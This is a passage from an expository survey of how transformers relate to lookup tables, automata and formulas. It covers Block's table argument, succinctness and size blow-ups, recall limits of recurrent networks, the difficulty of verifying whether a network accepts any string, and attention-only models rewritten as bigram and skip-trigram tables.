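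The second path uses a memorised addition table for single digits, which needs only 100 rows but covers all 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers. The network also uses this table outside arithmetic problems. The "6 plus 9" feature was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This intervention shows that the prediction depends on the table entry, which the key–value formula alone could not show.

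The network also uses the entries it looks up differently depending on the prompt. By default, the features for "4 plus 5" push the model towards the answer 9. In the prompt "(4 + 5) * 3", other features signal that a further step is coming, and the 9 contributes to the answer 27, so the lookup is one step in a longer computation. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which gives the same sum but isn't how the model computed it.

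### A missing row

A network might take all the entries in its small tables directly from training examples and fill the gaps by similarity to those examples. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests whether a transformer can do more than this, using the three-bit parity rule. The data came from a cellular automaton, a row of 101 cells that each hold one bit. At every step, a cell's new bit is the parity of its own old bit and those of its two neighbours. Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict these steps but withheld one of the eight entries in the rule's table, by ignoring the network's error on the new bit wherever that entry's three input bits occurred.

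Parity makes the missing row impossible to guess from similar ones. Suppose the row for 110 is missing, where the correct answer is 0.

| Bits that differ from 110 | Patterns | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010, 100, 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 000, 011, 101 | 0 |
| 3 | 001 | 1 |

The three most similar patterns all give the wrong answer, and so does a majority vote of the nearest five or of all seven. Weighting the votes by similarity doesn't help either. If a pattern that differs in d bits gets weight w(d), the correct answer leads by 3w(2) − 3w(1) − w(3), which can't be positive if more similar patterns get at least as much weight as less similar ones. Gray proves related results for several standard methods, and all the similarity-based methods tested on the raw bits scored zero.

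The transformers had another source of information because they predicted four steps in a row, each from their own previous predictions. A wrong bit for the missing pattern led to errors in nearby cells one step later, and the training program did count those errors. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps always determine the missing bits and that one step never does.

After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing row. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The training signal from later steps appears to be essential. On a related rule with a wider neighbourhood, all ten runs succeeded when this signal could flow back through the predicted steps, and none did when the network predicted only one step.

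This rules out the claim that a transformer can only repeat the answers it was trained on or copy them from similar inputs, at least if similarity means having more bits in common. A lookup table is still possible, because a network can easily hold all eight rows of this rule, including one learned indirectly during training. Gray's proof that a transformer block can compute any rule of this kind writes such a table into the weights, using eight hidden units, one for each pattern, with exactly one active on any input. Gray also fitted a polynomial to two of the successful networks and found the interactions between bits that parity requires. But every function of three bits can be written as such a polynomial, so the fit shows which function the networks compute and not how they compute it, and Gray claims no more than that.

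The training method may explain much of the transformer's success. Because the later cells determine the missing bit, even a table of eight adjustable numbers could in principle learn its missing entry if trained on the same four-step errors. The comparison with similarity-based methods is therefore better evidence for the value of learning from consequences than for anything special about transformers.

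Gray's second task gives better evidence that a network can recombine what it has learned. The network receives five six-bit numbers and must identify which two operations connect the first four, then apply the second operation to the fifth number. The seven operations form 49 ordered pairs, and training left out one pair at a time. On the four omitted pairs that Gray analyses in detail, average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%, compared with at most 18% for the similarity-based methods. Training included each operation in other pairs, so the network could reuse what it had learned there. There is a proof that similarity must fail on parity, but none for this task.

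### Block's table of conversations

If two systems always give the same answers, does it matter that one of them looks the answers up? Block argued that it does, by imagining a table that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.
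2. There are finitely many conversations that people can type in an hour, so a list of all the sensible ones is possible in principle.
3. A machine could search this list for a conversation that begins like the present one and type the next sentence from it. It would then respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks for an hour.
4. This machine isn't intelligent.
5. So the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

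The second and third premises restate the table construction. The fourth is the main philosophical claim. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote the list. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. In a footnote, he adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the list had come about by accident, because its processing would be just as elementary. He doesn't say exactly what richer processing would have to include.

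Block concludes that two systems with the same behaviour can differ in intelligence. If he is right, his table's lack of intelligence doesn't imply that a language model lacks it too, even though the equivalence theorem shows that the model is equivalent to a table. To draw that conclusion, one would also have to show that the model works like the table, but the counting argument shows that a large model can't store a separate answer for each context.

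### Does it matter that the table is impossible?

The most common reply to Block is that no such machine could exist. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated how long a conversation a table filling the universe could support. He allowed one bit of storage for every cube 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres wide, which grossly overestimates the storage available, and assumed that speech carries about 17 bits a second. The number of possible conversations therefore doubles about 17 times every second. The table could cover 37 seconds of conversation, or about 27 once the time for signals to cross the machine is included. A universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds to the 37-second figure. Language models hold open-ended conversations for much longer than this on ordinary hardware, so they can't be using an exhaustive table.

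McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs per turn, even after excluding most gibberish. Fifty turns would give 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ sequences. (McDermott writes 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, apparently a slip that makes no difference to the argument.)

Block anticipated this reply and answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a definition fails if it gives the wrong result in any possible case, even one nobody could build. This seems right about definitions. But according to McDermott, Copeland and Proudfoot argue that Turing never offered a definition, only a test for use in the actual world. A machine that can't exist is a weak counterexample to that more modest claim.

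Others have tried to make the size limit part of their account of intelligence. Aaronson describes one such reply to John Searle, who had argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. Critics answered that Searle's argument is appealing because we imagine something as simple as a giant table. They said that to explain how a compact and efficient program could pass, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. The reply is an inference to the best explanation, and it goes beyond the counting argument, which shows only that a compact program shares its parts between inputs.

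Block discusses a similar proposal, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential growth in search. He replies that this gives up the original definition, because it sets a condition on internal processing. The proposal may also exclude people if it requires avoiding exponential growth altogether, since human thinking may only postpone that growth. If postponing it for long enough is sufficient, some version of the table may count as intelligent too.

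McDermott's main objection is to the fourth premise. He starts with a program that models a person's mind well enough to hold a conversation. It stores beliefs and runs a loop that reads a remark, replies and updates the beliefs. He then replaces the reading step with a separate branch for every possible remark. Because the remark is known within each branch, a compiler can work out the reply in advance and substitute it for the code that would have computed it. Repeating this for every later turn until the hour runs out produces a program equivalent to Block's table. None of these steps changes the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it would lose its mental states. He concludes that if the original program has them, the table does too.

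The lack of a clear dividing line is weak evidence that nothing important has changed, since many small steps can add up to a large difference, and these steps do change how the program works. In McDermott's example, the original program stores the fact that the woman it models has a husband called Herb. The final table has no store of beliefs, because every reply that depended on it is already written out. An engineer could change the husband's name in every reply with one edit to the original program, but would have to find and edit each of those replies separately in the table.

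## How much larger must an equivalent simpler model be?

A lookup table has a separate row for every input, but other simple models can be much smaller. One state of an automaton can stand for many input histories, and one short formula can describe infinitely many strings. How much space this saves depends on the function, and for some functions that a small transformer can compute, even the smallest equivalent automaton is very large.

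### Remembering N bits

Suppose a program reads a string of bits and accepts it if the last bit equals the bit N places earlier. With N = 3, it accepts 010110, because the third and sixth bits are both 0.

A finite automaton for this task needs at least 2ᴺ states. Suppose that, when N = 3, the automaton were in the same state after reading 010 as after reading 011. It would still be in the same state after three more zeros, so it would accept both 010000 and 011000 or reject both. But it should accept 010000 and reject 011000. More generally, if two strings of N bits differ at position i, adding i zeros to each puts the end exactly N places after that position, and the automaton should then accept only one of them. So each of the 2ᴺ strings needs its own state. The exact minimum is 3 · 2ᴺ − 1 states, because the automaton must also record whether the latest comparison succeeded and reject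 strings that are still too short. For N = 100, that is about 4 × 10³⁰ states.

A hard-attention transformer can do the same task with N attention steps. In each step, every position copies what the previous position holds, so after N steps the last position holds the bit from N places back and can compare it with its own bit. With suitable position information, a single head could fetch that bit directly.

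The gap also depends on which simpler model we choose and how we measure its size. A recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, can store the last N bits and the latest verdict in N + 1 bits. A deterministic automaton needs about 2ᴺ states because it needs a separate state for each possible content of that memory. A nondeterministic automaton, which accepts if any of its possible runs accepts, needs only 2N + 2 states because it can guess which bit will matter and remember only that bit.

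*Three Models for the Description of Language* (Chomsky, 1956) uses a similar count to argue that no finite automaton can describe English. Two words in a sentence depend on each other if changing one makes the sentence ungrammatical until the other changes too, as with "if" and "then" or "either" and "or". When a sentence has m such pairs and the first words of all the pairs come before any of the second words, the automaton needs at least 2ᵐ states. Speakers can nest these constructions without a fixed limit, so no finite number of states is enough. *On the Limits of Finite-State Description* (Chomsky, 1956) gives the simpler example of strings that consist of a sequence followed by its mirror image, such as abba.

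Chomsky also noted that if sentences had a maximum length, a finite-state grammar would exist, since a list of sentences is one. But it would be too complex to be of much use or interest. The same is true of the lookup table for a language model with a context window.

### Two kinds of bound

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, compare transformers with other models by the size of their descriptions. The size of a model, written |M|, is the length of its shortest binary encoding. Let 𝒜 and ℬ be two kinds of model, such as transformers and automata. 𝒜 is f-more succinct than ℬ if there are languages L₁, L₂, L₃, … and models A₁, A₂, A₃, … in 𝒜 that recognise them, such that

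for all n and every B ∈ ℬ that recognises Lₙ: |B| > f(|Aₙ|).

ℬ has g-bounded expansion over 𝒜 if

for every A ∈ 𝒜 there is a B ∈ ℬ that recognises the same language, with |B| < g(|A|).

Succinctness is a lower bound on the blow-up that only has to hold for one well-chosen family of languages, called a witness family, whereas bounded expansion is an upper bound that has to hold for every model. For a particular trained network, the lower bound applies only if the network recognises one of the witness languages. The upper bound always applies, but the smallest equivalent model may be far smaller than it allows. For example, a network with billions of weights might accept every string, in which case an automaton with one state is equivalent.

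Gaps described as "exponential" can grow at very different rates. Bergsträßer and colleagues call a gap exponential if f(s) grows at least as fast as 2^(c·s^d) for some positive constants c and d, however small. With c = 1 and d = 0.1, a transformer of size ten billion would only require an equivalent of size greater than 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is far below the transformer's own size. The gap eventually becomes large, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it is large at the size of any existing model.

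### A counter that attention can check

The main theorem starts from a small program that checks whether a string counts correctly in binary. For four bits, the string has the form

0000 a₁ # 0001 a₂ # 0010 a₃ # … # 1111 a₁₆ #

where the spaces are only for readability and each aₖ is one of the letters a, b and c. Some pairs of letters may follow each other and others may not.

At each # sign, one attention step finds the closest earlier # and compares the four-bit numbers in front of the two signs. Adding one to a binary number changes its rightmost 0 to a 1 and any 1s after it to 0s, and leaves the other bits unchanged. A short true-or-false formula over the eight bits can therefore test whether the count went up by one. Another attention step tests whether the latest letter may follow the one before it. The program also checks that the count starts at 0000 and ends at 1111, and a last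 step looks for any position where a check failed.

The shortest string that passes has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in total. With N bits instead of four, it has (N + 2) · 2ᴺ symbols, while the program grows only polynomially with N. For N = 20, the string is about 23 million symbols long.

### From one row to a grid

Bergsträßer and colleagues then stack many of these rows into a grid with 2ᴺ columns and any number of rows. Each cell holds a square tile with a number on each side, and two tiles may touch only if the numbers on the touching sides are equal. The string lists the tiles row by row, with each tile's column number in front of it in N bits.

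To check a tile against its left neighbour, attention again selects the closest earlier #. To check it against the tile in the previous row, attention selects the most recent # with the same column number. The attention score counts how many of the column number's N bits agree, so it is highest when all N do. The matching tile is one row back, or (N + 2) · 2ᴺ symbols earlier, but the network doesn't need to count this distance because it finds the tile by its column number.

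These tiles can record the computation of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one step at a time. In a standard translation, each row of tiles represents the tape at one step, and the numbers are chosen so that two rows fit together only if the upper one shows the machine's next step. A correct tiling therefore records a complete run.

For the witness family, Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that counts in binary on a tape with 2ⁿ bits, from all 0s to all 1s. This takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps, so a correct tiling has at least that many rows, and the shortest accepted string is at least that long. The transformer that checks the tiling has size polynomial in n.

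| n | Bits in the machine's counter | Minimum length of an accepted string |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 6 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 9 | 512 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ |

An automaton for the same language needs more states than the shortest accepted string has symbols. Suppose it visited some state twice while reading that string. We could then delete the symbols between the two visits, and the automaton would still accept the rest, which is shorter. So it never repeats a state on its shortest accepted string, and it must have more than 2^(2ⁿ) states. This argument also covers nondeterministic automata. (The same tiling construction makes it extremely hard, in the worst case, to check whether a transformer accepts any string at all or whether two transformers are equivalent.)

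### Formulas and recurrent networks

Temporal logic formulas and recurrent networks for the witness languages must also be larger than the transformers, but exponentially rather than doubly exponentially. The shortest string that satisfies a temporal formula has length at most exponential in the formula's size. A formula whose shortest satisfying string has length 2^(2ⁿ) must therefore have size at least exponential in n.

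A recurrent network whose memory holds D numbers of k bits each can be in at most 2^(kD) states, so it works like an automaton with at most that many states. To have more than 2^(2ⁿ) states, it needs more than 2ⁿ bits of memory. For n = 9, this lower bound is only 512 bits, although an automaton would need more than 10¹⁵⁴ states.

Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove upper bounds for every hard-attention transformer. They show that each number the network computes takes at most polynomially many bits, so only finitely many vectors can occur at a position. For each layer and each possible vector, they then write a formula that is true exactly where the layer produces that vector. When attention selects the rightmost of the best-scoring earlier positions, for example, the formula requires that some earlier position holds the selected vector, that no position before it scores higher, and that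 no position between it and the current one scores as high. The final formula is at most exponentially larger than the network, which improves on the doubly exponential bound from the 2023 proof by Yang, Chiang and Angluin. Converting the formula into an automaton can add another exponential, so the automaton is at most doubly exponentially larger than the network.

| Target of the conversion | Blow-up for the witness family | Blow-up for every hard-attention transformer | Conversion back to a transformer |
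|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal formula | At least exponential | At most exponential | At most polynomial |
| Finite automaton | At least doubly exponential | At most doubly exponential | At most exponential, for star-free languages |
| Recurrent network with fixed precision | At least exponential | At most exponential, counted in bits of memory | Not always possible |

Converting a formula back into a transformer adds little size because one attention step can handle each temporal operator. For instance, to test whether "φ since ψ" holds, the network attends to the most recent earlier position where ψ is true or φ is false, and checks whether ψ is true there.

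The upper bounds are far too large to be useful for big networks. A hard-attention network with GPT-3's width, 12,288 numbers of 16 bits at each position, would have about 10⁵⁹¹⁸⁵ possible vectors, and the construction requires a formula for each of them. GPT-3's lookup table has only about 10⁹⁶²⁸ rows, so for a network with a fixed context window, the conversion could produce a formula larger than the table. The formula would cover strings of any length, which the table does not, and a much shorter equivalent formula might exist.

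### The witness strings don't fit in a context window

The doubly exponential gap disappears once inputs have a maximum length. For n = 5, the shortest accepted string has at least 4.3 billion symbols, more than current models' context windows hold. The network rejects every string that fits into such a window, so an automaton with a single state can match it there. By contrast, an automaton for the N-places-back task still needs at least 2ᴺ states in any window of 2N or more symbols, because strings of at most 2N symbols are enough to distinguish the 2ᴺ beginnings.

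It's also hard to see how training could produce the witness networks. No feasible training set could contain a string that the network for n = 6 accepts, because the shortest one has more than 10¹⁹ symbols. A network that rejects everything would therefore fit the training data equally well. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the learnability of succinct transformers as an open question and describe the evidence so far as mixed.

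### Softmax attention

Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness of softmax transformers to future work and cite *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) as a first attempt. That paper proves that if every number in a softmax transformer, including those inside attention, has a fixed number of bits, the length of the shortest string it accepts is at most exponential in the transformer's size.

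Because of the rounding, such a network can count earlier positions only up to some threshold. A temporal formula whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position" can therefore express everything the network does, and it is at most exponentially larger. If any string satisfies such a formula, one of polynomial length does. The exponential bound is the best possible. A one-layer network with p-bit numbers can accept exactly the strings with at least 2ᵖ a's, and an automaton needs 2ᵖ + 1 states to accept the same strings.

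Therefore, no polynomial-size softmax transformer of this kind can recognise the witness languages, whose shortest strings are doubly exponentially long. The abstract of *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* refers to fixed-precision transformers in general, but the proof of the doubly exponential gap applies to hard attention and doesn't extend to these softmax networks.

Some of their languages might still need a doubly exponential automaton for a different reason. A language with short strings can need a large automaton. For example, the N-places-back task accepts strings of N + 1 bits but needs more than 2ᴺ states. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies the automata for fixed-precision softmax transformers without position vectors. These automata can stay in a state but never return to one they have left, because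 the network can't remove a stored key or value. One of the paper's bounds on the longest chain of states grows linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with the size of each attention head. This is a bound on how many states the automaton can pass through on a single string, not on its total number of states.

The result changes again when attention uses higher precision. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that if the number of bits used in attention grows with the logarithm of the input length, no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the shortest accepted string, even for two-layer networks. So there are at least three answers to how succinct transformers are, depending on how a theorem models attention and rounding.

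### Recall and copying

For recurrent networks, gaps also appear at ordinary input lengths. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple lookup task. The model reads N symbols and then a number p, and has to output the symbol at position p.

A one-layer softmax transformer can do this with vectors whose dimension grows only with log N. Each position has its own vector, and these vectors are nearly orthogonal. The dot product of a vector with itself is at least 3/4, and with any other it is at most 1/4. The network uses the vector for p as its query and multiplies the scores by a factor η. If η is at least 2 ln(3N), which is about 16 for N = 1,000, the correct position gets at least 3/4 of the attention.

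A recurrent network reads all the symbols before it receives p, the position of the one it needs. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe this as a message between two people. Alice has the symbols, runs the network on them and sends its memory to Bob, who has p and finishes the run. Since Bob could have any p, the message must determine every symbol. If the symbols are bits, there are 2ᴺ possible sequences, so the memory needs at least N bits, however complicated the network's update rule is. The count is the same as in the N-places-back task.

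*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for copying a string of L random tokens. A model whose memory has |S| possible states can copy at most |S| different strings correctly, because its memory after the last input token determines everything it writes next. With D possible tokens there are Dᴸ strings, so the model fails with probability at least 1 − |S|/Dᴸ. A two-layer transformer can look up where the last n tokens it wrote occurred in the input and output the token that followed them. It makes mistakes only if some sequence of n tokens occurs twice in the input, and the chance of that is below L²/Dⁿ. Vectors with dimension proportional to n · log D are enough for this lookup, so the length of string the transformer can copy reliably grows exponentially with n.

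The transformer needs fewer parameters for these tasks, but it doesn't use less working memory. It stores keys and values for every token it reads, so its memory use grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues point out that this is close to the minimum memory needed for copying. For a model with seven billion parameters, *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full attention layer stores 512 MiB at a context of about 32,000 tokens, while a recurrent layer stores 1.05 MiB at any length.

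Sometimes the transformer has to be the larger model. Bhattamishra and colleagues also show that a recurrent network of constant size can recognise strings of correctly matched brackets of two types, nested at most two deep, while a one-layer transformer must grow almost in proportion to the input length. With a second layer, the transformer no longer has to grow this fast. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) describes a recall task for which a purely recurrent model has to grow linearly with the vocabulary, and a pure transformer's working memory has to grow linearly with the context. A three-layer model that combines the two can limit its attention to a window proportional to the vocabulary.

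### Is memory the real limit?

The memory bounds are weak at the sizes people use. Jelassi and colleagues note that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which is about the length of GPT-3's context window. The recurrent layer in Merrill and colleagues' model stores about 8.8 million bits. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 carry about 17.6 million bits, so three such layers could in principle store them all.

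Recurrent networks often fail on inputs much smaller than their memory could store. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained models on the lookup task with 64 possible symbols. One-layer transformers with vectors of 64 numbers reached near-perfect accuracy within a few thousand training steps, while the recurrent models got worse at lengths over 100, even with up to six layers and a memory of 256 numbers. Storing a hundred such symbols takes 600 bits, and a memory of 256 16-bit numbers holds 4,096. Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory models to learn to copy strings of up to 300 characters. The theorems correctly predict which type of model does better, but lack of storage can't explain the difference at these lengths.

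*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) measured how much recurrent models can learn to recall. Linear attention is a recurrent design that adds every new key and value to a matrix of fixed size. After training on random key-value pairs, a model whose matrix had S entries could recall about S/32 pairs. The pairs came from 4,096 keys and 4,096 values, so each carried at most 24 bits. Even with 16-bit entries, the matrix would use 512 bits per pair, about 20 times what the counting argument requires.

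That is still a large capacity. One layer, with the memory size of a layer in Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models, recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of 16,000 tokens. Ordinary language-model training left much of this capacity unused, perhaps because only about 1.7% of the tokens in their text sample completed a rare pair that had occurred earlier in the same context. Recall improved when they repeated sentences in the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from a long context, without changing the architecture.

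The lower bounds also need a limit on precision, since a single number with unlimited digits could store any string. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that without this limit, bounds in bits don't restrict how many numbers the memory contains. According to the same paper, Wen and colleagues proved in 2024 that a recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than its input can't retrieve everything from that input, even if it uses chain of thought to write intermediate tokens before it answers.

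### What a blow-up shows

A large blow-up shows that the simpler kind of model has no compact way to express some structure in the function. In the N-places-back task, the N bits vary independently. A transformer can leave each bit at its own position and retrieve the one it needs, but an automaton can't store the bits separately, so it needs a state for every combination of them.

The blow-up doesn't show how a trained network exploits that structure, because the size of the smallest automaton depends only on the function. One transformer might pass each bit along by one place per layer, while another uses position information to fetch it in a single step. Both are equivalent to the same automaton with 3 · 2ᴺ − 1 states. We could distinguish them by changing the vector at the position halfway between the two bits in a middle layer. This would change the output of the network that passes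 the bit along, but not the output of the one that fetches it directly.

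## When can an equivalent simpler model be found, checked and used?

A theorem that guarantees an equivalent simpler model is of little practical use if nobody can obtain the model or learn anything from it. We can break tractability down into five tests:

- Build: can someone construct the simpler model from the network's weights?
- Store: does it fit on a computer?
- Run: does it produce outputs in a reasonable time?
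- Check: can someone establish that it matches the network?
- Use: does it answer questions about the network that were hard to answer before?

The table applies them to a language model with GPT-3's vocabulary and context window. The automaton column instead assumes a hard-attention transformer that accepts or rejects strings, because a conversion procedure exists for that case.

| Test | Chain with contexts as states | Full lookup table | Finite automaton | Small n-gram model |
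|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Only by running the network on every context | Only by running the network on every context | Yes in principle, at a cost that can be doubly exponential | Yes, but usually from counts in text, not from the weights |
| Store | No | No | Only if the function has a small automaton | Yes |
| Run | Yes, if the network computes each row on request | Not without storing it | Yes, one step per symbol | Yes |
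| Check | True by construction | True by construction | Very hard in the worst case | Easy to refute as an exact match |
| Use | Little at this size | Nothing that building it hadn't already shown | Yes, with standard algorithms | Yes, for short-range patterns |

The chain passes the running test only because the network computes its transitions, so in practice the two are the same model. The full table would make some hard questions easy. For example, one could scan the rows to find out whether any prompt leads to a certain token, but filling in the table would already have revealed the answer. A small n-gram model takes little compute to run, but it isn't equivalent to the network if the network makes different predictions for even one pair of contexts that end in the same n−1 tokens.

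### Does the network accept anything?

Much of the theory of checking concerns whether a given network accepts any string at all. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, explain why this matters in practice. Suppose a network should accept only files in which a value follows every key. To verify this, we check whether the network accepts any string that has a key without a value. Checking whether a transformer is equivalent to a simpler model is in general at least as hard as checking whether it accepts any string, because the simpler model could be the one-state automaton that rejects everything.

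It is easy to check whether a deterministic automaton accepts any string. We mark every state that some string can reach, and the automaton accepts something exactly if one of the marked states is accepting. To check whether two automata are equivalent, we run them side by side and look for a reachable pair of states in which only one of them accepts. Two automata with 1,000 states each have at most a million pairs, and the method takes polynomial time.

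Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that both problems are EXPSPACE-complete for hard-attention transformers. This means an algorithm can solve them with memory exponential in the network's size, and they are at least as hard as every other problem solvable within that much memory. The algorithm rewrites the network as an exponentially larger temporal formula, then tests the formula using memory polynomial in the formula's size. Converting the network into an automaton first wouldn't help, because the automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the network.

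The complexity also depends on the architecture. An "encoder" in this table is a transformer in which every position can attend to every other. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked in exponential time, given the right evidence.

| Model | Difficulty of deciding whether it accepts any string |
|---|---|
| Deterministic finite automaton | Polynomial time |
| Hard-attention transformer | EXPSPACE-complete |
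| Hard-attention transformer whose heads pick the leftmost of the best-scoring earlier positions | In NEXPTIME |
| Encoder with a fixed number of bits per number | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Encoder with average-hard attention and rich position information | Undecidable, even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the length |
| The same encoder, with inputs of at most n tokens | NP-complete if n is written as n strokes, NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in binary |
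| Softmax transformer with two attention layers, no position information and no masking | Undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every such network, however long it runs. Setting a maximum input length makes the problem decidable, because an algorithm can try every string up to that length, but the problem can still be very hard. A limit of a million tokens takes only 20 bits to write in binary, so the strings to search can be exponentially longer than the problem statement.

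*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for two-layer softmax transformers. A head that attends equally to all positions computes the share of a's in the string. A feed-forward layer keeps this number at every position that holds a b and replaces it with zero elsewhere. The next head averages these values over all positions, which gives the share of a's times the share of b's. Two attention layers can therefore test quadratic equations in the numbers of each letter, and with enough extra letters, any polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic ones. A network that tests this system accepts some string exactly if the original equation has a solution in natural numbers. No algorithm can decide this for every equation, which was the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, so no algorithm can decide for every two-layer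 softmax transformer whether it accepts any string.

Tests can mislead even if they cover every string of up to a billion symbols. Consider the language of strings with at least one b that satisfy A² = 61B² + 1, where A is the number of a's and B is the number of b's. A two-layer network can recognise this language, but the shortest string in it has 1,766,319,049 a's and 226,153,980 b's. On all of those tests, the network would therefore give the same answers as one that rejects every string. The construction needs numbers whose precision grows with the input, so it doesn't work with a fixed number of bits.

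### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These results apply to algorithms that must be right for every network, but a particular network may be easy to check. If its last layer ignores the input, for example, we can see at once that it gives every string the same answer. We can also show that a network accepts something by finding one string it accepts. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their hardness proof requires transformers that encode large counters, so networks that can't do this may be easier to verify.

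A method that sometimes fails to reach an answer can also be useful. According to the study of encoders by Sälzer and colleagues, all existing methods for verifying safety properties of transformers are incomplete in this sense, so the complexity results don't apply to them directly. There are few such methods. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) names only two works on transformers, both about whether small changes to the input can change the output.

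Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, show that an undecidable problem can be manageable on ordinary examples. They study C-RASP, a small programming language that theorists use as a model of what transformers can learn. Its programs count how often a condition has held so far in the string. No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts any string. Jiang and colleagues translated the programs into a language for embedded control systems, which has good verification software. Their tool searched for a smaller version of a given C-RASP program, and the verifier either proved the two equivalent or returned a string on which they differ. That string then guided the next search. Within a limit of 300 seconds, the method succeeded for 15 of 18 benchmark languages, and verification took 10 to 91 seconds.

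These were short programs, not trained networks. To use the method on a network, one would first need a program that matches it, and that match would also have to be checked.

Testing outputs alone can't solve the problem of checking equivalence either. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier without access to the weights may have to try every input, since the network could give a wrong output on just one of them. Random tests give a weaker guarantee. If two models agree on 10,000 randomly drawn inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from the same source.

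### Attention-only models as tables

One exact rewriting does well on all five tests. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies small language models that have attention but no feed-forward layers. To simplify the equations, it also leaves out layer normalisation and most of the treatment of positions.

A transformer with no layers uses a matrix E to turn the current token into a vector and a matrix U to turn that vector into scores for the next token. Multiplying the two matrices gives a table, UE, with one row and one column per vocabulary token, where each entry is the score for one token following another. So the network is exactly a bigram model with UE as its table.

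With one attention layer, the scores at position i are

UE t(i) + the sum, over all heads h and positions j up to i, of Aₕ(i, j) · UOₕE t(j).

Here t(i) is the one-hot vector for the token at position i. Aₕ(i, j) is the share of attention that head h at position i gives to position j, and Oₕ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The attention shares are a softmax over the scores t(i)ᵀ EᵀQₕE t(j), where Qₕ combines the head's query and key matrices.

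Each head therefore has two tables. EᵀQₕE contains the attention score for every pair of a current token and an earlier token. UOₕE contains the effect of attending to each earlier token on the score of every possible next token. Together they describe skip-trigrams, patterns such as "keep … in mind", in which an earlier token and the current one affect the next. The tables don't give each skip-trigram a fixed score, because the softmax makes the attention to one earlier token depend on the scores of the others.

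With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. A model with 12 heads has 25 tables, which take up about 125 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry and are easy to store. The equation follows from multiplying out the layers, so checking it requires no experiments.

The tables also show things that weren't apparent from the raw weights. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied, meaning they raised the score of the token they attended to. The tables explain a strange kind of error too. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because "in" and "at" affect only how much attention "keep" receives, while the effect on "mind" and "bay" depends only on "keep".

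This is evidence about mechanism because every term in the equation is a route through the network. Removing a head removes exactly its term, so the equation correctly predicts the result of that intervention. A table filled in by running the network on many inputs could contain the same four wrong predictions, but it wouldn't show that a single head caused them all.

Even so, nobody can keep billions of entries in mind. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of these models to knowing how to query a large database.

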